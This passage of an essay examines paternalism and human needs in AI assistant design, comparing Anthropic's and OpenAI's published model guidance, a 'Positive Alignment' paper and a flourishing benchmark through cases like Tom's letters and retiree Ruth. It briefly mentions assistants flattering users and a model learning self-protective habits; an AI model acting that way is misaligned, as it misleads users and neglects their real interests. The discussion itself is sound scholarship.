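Their examples of acceptable paternalistic software are mostly things that people choose for themselves. Someone who is going out drinking might install a program that stops him from sending messages until he solves a sum. On Dworkin's definition this is not paternalism, because the drinker has consented. Either way, a similar arrangement could work well for Tom, who could ask the assistant in January to make him attempt every letter first, with a way to cancel on the night before an operation.

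The model has two limitations that matter for teaching people skills. It treats a person's skills as fixed at the time of the interaction, although London and Heidari acknowledge that practice changes them. It therefore leaves out the reason for withholding the translation, which is what Tom will be able to do next year. The model also treats his values as fixed, so it cannot resolve the objection that designers shape what he wants.

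### Whether proof of a universal need would be enough

Even if researchers proved that everyone needs competence, including people who don't care about it, designers could not conclude that Tom should write his own letter in Italian. Knowing Italian is only one way to meet that need, and he may already meet it by being an excellent carpenter.

Sometimes there is no doubt about what a person needs or what would meet that need. Everyone needs blood, and a patient who has lost too much may die without a transfusion. Yet doctors in many countries let a competent adult Jehovah's Witness refuse one. As Dworkin notes, we give competent patients the right to decide about their treatment although we know some will damage their health. If proof of a universal need were enough to justify force, it would justify transfusing these patients against their will. Conly could say that doctors are sometimes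 wrong to hold back, but she wants to help people achieve their own goals, and a transfusion might save the patient's life while defeating the goal he cares about most.

Like Sen and Nussbaum, London and Heidari think people should generally be free not to use their capabilities. For example, someone who works very long hours because he loves his job should not have to take a holiday. But they think society may reasonably prohibit some extremely dangerous activities, such as climbing steep mountains without safety gear, if the prohibition meets their conditions for justified paternalism.

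Compulsion would also be a poor way to provide purpose or recognition. A designer who made Tom do exercises could not make him find them worthwhile, and overruling him would not win him his mother-in-law's respect. Structure is easier to impose, as prison timetables show, so anyone who believes people need it should be especially careful about consent.

Proof that a need is universal would still give governments a strong reason to make sure people can meet it, and designers a reason to have an assistant mention it to someone who seems to be neglecting it. Tom's assistant could ask whether he would like to try translating the letter himself first. If he says no, it should translate it for him.

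## How AI design documents handle human needs

Companies that build AI assistants have to decide how to treat people like Tom before knowing anything about them. Some publish long documents describing how they want their models to behave. Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to consider users' long-term interests as well as their requests, but they set different limits on this. Neither works from a list of human needs like Max-Neef's.

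In *Needs-aware artificial intelligence* (2022), Ryan Watkins and Soheil Human called for systems that serve human needs, and argued that the current concept of a need was limiting what AI could become. Their criticism applies to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave. One of its stated goals is models "aligned with the needs of users and developers", where developers are customers who build their own products on OpenAI's models. A shop that wants a chatbot to answer questions about its stock doesn't suffer serious harm without one, so "needs" here means roughly what people want the product to do.

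### Long-term flourishing without paternalism

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which came out in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its model, Claude. Anthropic lists five things that Claude has to take into account in order to be helpful:

- Immediate desires: what the user is asking for, taken neither too literally nor too freely. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several.
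- Final goals: the reason for the request. Someone who asks Claude to fix a bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it finds.
- Background standards: things the user expects but might not think to mention, such as keeping to the same programming language.
- Autonomy: the user's right to decide about their own life and work. Claude can object to the way a user wants a bug fixed, but should then fix it that way.
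- Wellbeing: the user's long-term flourishing. If a user says their boss will fire them unless the code works, Claude might consider whether to say something about the stress.

Anthropic's guidance to Claude on helping people mostly concerns what they want, including wants they haven't mentioned. The guidance comes closest to needs when it discusses wellbeing. There, Anthropic wants Claude to draw on what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life, rather than on a list of goods. People generally think that flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation do harm, that moralizing is disrespectful, and that honesty and support for a person's growth show real care.

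Few people would object to any of that, but received wisdom about purpose and structure is less reliable because it varies so much with place and period. The preachers who taught English factory workers to be punctual thought they were passing on wisdom, but a courtier at Versailles would have given very different advice.

Anthropic also considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may have no wish to learn how to write it. The situation is different if they have said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for them. By this standard, Tom can have his letters translated every week if he only wants them sent. If he has said he wants to learn Italian, the assistant should take that into account.

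The test resembles the informed-desire theory of wellbeing. The assistant has to guess what Tom would conclude, so designers could again attribute their own wishes to him. Anthropic tries to limit such guesses by telling Claude not to assume too much about what users "really" want, and to ask when a request is ambiguous. Asking is the better safeguard because it lets Tom reflect for himself.

People can also endorse something that harms them. Suppose a widower, after careful thought, prefers talking to a chatbot to seeing his old friends. If he needs human company whether or not he wants it, relying on the chatbot is bad for him even though he endorses it. Anthropic partly allows for this by advising Claude to provide emotional support while making clear that it matters for the person to have other sources of support.

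Anthropic generally prefers to train good judgement rather than strict rules, partly because of how models generalise from what they learn. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help when someone mentioned their feelings, even when this did them no good, Anthropic worries that it might pick up a broader tendency to protect itself instead of meeting people's needs. A rule that assistants should encourage every user to find a purpose could go wrong in the same way. A man who wants a film to watch would get a suggestion about volunteering every evening, and the designers could claim to have met his needs when the assistant hadn't helped him.

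A business can also limit how far Claude attends to a user's wellbeing. A company that builds a product on Claude can tell it not to discuss emotionally difficult topics, and Anthropic wants Claude to comply because the company may well have a legitimate reason. For example, an airline's booking assistant does not have to comfort a passenger whose marriage is ending. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to decide how much latitude to give users, because protecting their wellbeing can conflict with respecting their autonomy.

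### Instructions before outcomes

OpenAI relies more heavily on rules about whose instructions take priority. Rules that nobody can override come first, followed by the company's other instructions, then developers' instructions, then users', and finally guidelines that give way to context. OpenAI puts as many of its own instructions as it can among the guidelines, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

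Under these rules, an assistant may consider a user's long-term goals when it answers, but it must not pursue goals that its instructions neither state nor imply. If a user has fallen out with a colleague, the assistant can suggest what to say, but it must never message the colleague on its own initiative. It also may not go beyond what the user has agreed to, even if doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. So it could tell the unemployed man about a training course but could not enrol him in it, and it could politely object if he asked for help with a plan that would hurt him.

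OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a reason for this restraint. The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If it trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for an enormous number of people. A company that refuses this role is less likely to be wrong about what those people need.

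OpenAI says it intends to train its models to benefit users, and not to increase revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". It can't avoid having some view about what is good for users, because somebody has to judge which time is beneficial. If a man spends three hours an evening discussing films with his assistant, a hedonist might count all three as beneficial, while an objective-list theorist might count very little of the time.

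OpenAI also tells its models to assume, without evidence to the contrary, that a user has a weak preference for self-actualization, kindness, the pursuit of truth and the general flourishing of humanity. Self-actualization, the last of Maslow's needs, is close to purpose, so OpenAI treats purpose as something most users probably want a little, and users can set that assumption aside. This protects the recluse from unwanted advice, but it does much less for someone who suffers from a lack of purpose and never mentions it.

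One of OpenAI's examples closely resembles Tom's case. A developer has told the assistant to act as a mathematics tutor and give only hints, but a ninth-grade student tells it to ignore this and solve her algebra problem. OpenAI wants the assistant to keep giving hints because the developer has more authority than the student. Her need for competence is not part of the reasoning. OpenAI expects developers who restrict people too much to lose out to competitors, which may protect adults like Tom, but students rarely choose their school's software. The restriction is still easier to defend in her case than in Tom's, because she is a child and her course is meant to teach her algebra.

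OpenAI defers less to users about isolation than Anthropic does. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in October 2025 the company added a section on supporting people's ties to the wider world, even if they see the assistant as a kind of companion. The section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. OpenAI put this among the rules that nobody can override, so a user can't turn it off by saying she doesn't want other people in her life. In effect, the company treats contact with others as a need, whether or not people want it. Anthropic's test might permit more, since a recluse who had thought it over could endorse relying on a chatbot for company. The practical difference may be small, because OpenAI's rule restricts how the assistant behaves, and a recluse can still talk to it all day.

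Age is another exception. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) says that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults, and it bases its principles for users aged 13 to 17 on developmental science. When a teenager is at serious risk, OpenAI wants its models to encourage the involvement of parents or other trusted adults and to make clear that AI cannot replace real-world care. Here "needs" does mean things people must have to avoid harm. Like Nussbaum, who would make children go to school, OpenAI is more willing to act on a view of what is good for people when they are young. In August 2026, it clarified its guidance on teenagers' relationships with the assistant. None of the other changes it listed, such as a new section on what models can and cannot do, concerned adults' long-term interests.

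### Flourishing that users define

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI designers to do more than prevent harm. The group includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They compare AI safety research with twentieth-century psychology, which mostly studied illness and learned much less about what makes a life go well. They picture a model's possible behaviour as a landscape with some dangerous areas. Safety rules keep the model out of those areas but leave a wide middle ground where its answers do no obvious harm and little good. They want researchers to identify the good areas and train models towards them.

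Giving people what they prefer would not be enough. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of answers, but Laukkonen and colleagues point out that people may prefer flattery to the truth, as they did in Cheng's experiment, or a quick answer to one that helps them understand.

Designers who aim at flourishing need some account of what it is. Laukkonen and colleagues describe four families of theory, counting perfectionism separately from objective lists, and decline to choose among them. They suggest that the goods these theories describe reinforce each other. For example, someone who develops virtues can achieve worthwhile goals, which satisfies her desires and makes her happy. Many good lives may well go like this, but designers need guidance most when the theories disagree. They disagree about the recluse, and an assistant still has to decide whether to bring up the choir.

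Laukkonen and colleagues argue that users and communities should define flourishing for themselves. People who only want an assistant to follow their instructions could have one, and others could choose an assistant that helps them act on their longer-term goals. The group calls this "consented guidance" and contrasts it with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets or enforces the goals. If Tom asks his assistant in January to make him attempt every letter himself, the hints it gives him are consented guidance.

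However, users and their communities will sometimes disagree. An assistant that reflected the values of Boston's West End, for example, might discourage a bookish boy from doing his homework. Laukkonen and colleagues want many overlapping authorities, with ways to resolve disputes, so that no single institution decides for everybody. That would help the boy only if his choice of assistant counted for more than his neighbours' views.

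People who define flourishing for themselves may also know too little about the alternatives, like the orphan who grew up as a monk. To get round this problem, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought more clearly and had longer to deliberate, and then act on that. Laukkonen and colleagues do not assume that people's ideas of a good life would converge. If those ideas do not converge, better information might still help the monk choose, but it would not produce a list of what everybody needs.

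### What a flourishing benchmark measures

A benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing AI models. Safety benchmarks test for failures such as false statements or toxic language. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025), Hilliard and colleagues introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, an early attempt to test for something positive.

The benchmark scores models' answers in seven areas: character, relationships, happiness, meaning and purpose, health, finances, and faith. The first six match those of the Global Flourishing Study. Purpose is included, but structure and recognition are not separate areas, so a model could score well while giving little help to people who lack them.

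Other language models judge many of the answers, so a high score shows that those models approved of what the assistant wrote but doesn't show whether it improved anyone's life. A user might read an excellent answer about finding a purpose and change nothing. Fonseca and colleagues' study of simulated caregivers had the same limitation. The tests that OpenAI released in March 2026 instead check whether its models follow the Model Spec, but they can't show whether following it is good for users.

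Hilliard and colleagues combine the scores for the seven areas using a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and then takes a root, penalising uneven results. For two areas, scores of 50 and 50 have a geometric mean of 50, while scores of 90 and 10 have a geometric mean of 30, although both pairs have an ordinary average of 50. A model whose answers neglect faith will therefore score lower overall, even if its users are not religious.

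### Choosing between a schedule and a volunteer group

The way designers combine scores for different needs can affect what an assistant does, even if the results of each option are predictable. In a made-up example, Ruth has just retired and scores 3 out of 10 for purpose, 8 for structure and 4 for recognition. Her assistant could plan her days in detail and praise her for keeping to the plan (option X), or help her join a group of volunteers who repair furniture, which would upset her routine a little (option Y).

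| | Purpose | Structure | Recognition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth now | 3 | 8 | 4 | 15 |
| Option X: tight schedule and praise | 3 | 10 | 6 | 19 |
| Option Y: volunteer group | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 |

X has the higher total score, 19 to 17, partly because the schedule raises a score that was already high. A designer who thinks each need has a minimum level might instead add up how far Ruth's scores fall below 5. Her total shortfall would be 2 points under X, because her purpose score would stay at 3, and zero under Y. Small changes to either rule can reverse the result or produce a tie. Lower figures are better in the last three rows of this table.

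| Rule | Option X | Option Y | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 19 | 17 | X |
| Add the scores, counting purpose twice | 22 | 23 | Y |
| Multiply the scores, as for a geometric mean | 180 | 180 | Tie |
| Add the points missing below 3 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Add the points missing below 5 | 2 | 0 | Y |
| Add the points missing below 9 | 9 | 10 | X |

Evidence about needs can count against some rules for combining scores on different needs. If nothing else can substitute for purpose, designers should not simply add the scores, because extra structure could then make up for a lack of purpose.

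Evidence can also partly guide the choice of weights. Paul and colleagues found that purpose and time structure were about equally linked to mental health, so their finding offers a designer who wants to improve Ruth's mental health no reason to give purpose double weight. But someone who thinks worthwhile aims are good in themselves might do so anyway, and a study of mental health could not show that this was a mistake.

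The thresholds raise a similar problem. Even if researchers found that people who score below 5 are ill much more often than people who score above it, somebody would still have to decide how much extra illness makes a shortfall serious. A threshold of 3 might suit a standard of a minimally decent life, and 9 a standard of a flourishing one. Surprisingly, the most demanding of these standards favours the schedule.

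The scores may also measure the wrong thing. Ruth might rate her recognition at 6 because she enjoys the assistant's praise, although nobody she knows thinks any better of her. If the praise is a pseudo-satisfier, her recognition is still 4, so the total for X falls to 17 and the options tie. Gough also describes needs as satiable, so if 8 is already as much structure as Ruth can use, a tighter schedule does nothing for her. With both corrections, X comes to 15, the same as her current total, but a company that relied on her own ratings would still score it at 19.

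Ruth has asked the assistant to leave her undisturbed for a month, and none of these sums takes that into account. A designer who follows her preferences would choose neither option. The designer could add a score for autonomy and lower it whenever the assistant ignored a request, but then a big enough gain in purpose could outweigh her refusal. A right to decline would rule out overriding her, however high the total. Facts about her needs can't establish whether she has that right, just as they can't for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood.

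A designer who follows the capability approach would offer Y and accept a refusal. The volunteer group gives Ruth a real opportunity to be useful among people who might come to respect her. Praise from the assistant doesn't, and she can already plan her own days. Even an offer can disturb someone who wants to be left alone, so the best time to make it is when she asks for the month. The assistant could ask whether she would like to hear about the group once the month is over and, if she says no, drop the subject. One more month without much purpose is unlikely to do her serious harm. If she wanted ten years, there would be more reason to bring the group up again.

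Anthropic and OpenAI would both want their models to respect Ruth's decision. Anthropic regards flattery as corrosive, which is also a reason against X if Ruth hasn't earned the praise. OpenAI would not let the assistant sign her up for the group without asking her.

The right response would be harder to determine if Ruth had told the assistant in the spring to keep pushing her to get out more. On Laukkonen and colleagues' view, she consented to guidance then, but she now seems to have suspended it. OpenAI's rule is that when the same person gives conflicting instructions, the later one takes precedence. Under Anthropic's approach, Claude would have to consider which instruction she would endorse on reflection, and ask her if that wasn't clear.

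Ruth can answer for herself, so her assistant doesn't have to know whether purpose should count twice, but the company that built it may still have to decide. If the company trains its models to do well on a flourishing benchmark, the benchmark's weights will influence what the models suggest to people who haven't said what they want. Users could at least object to the weights if the company published them, as Anthropic and OpenAI publish their instructions.
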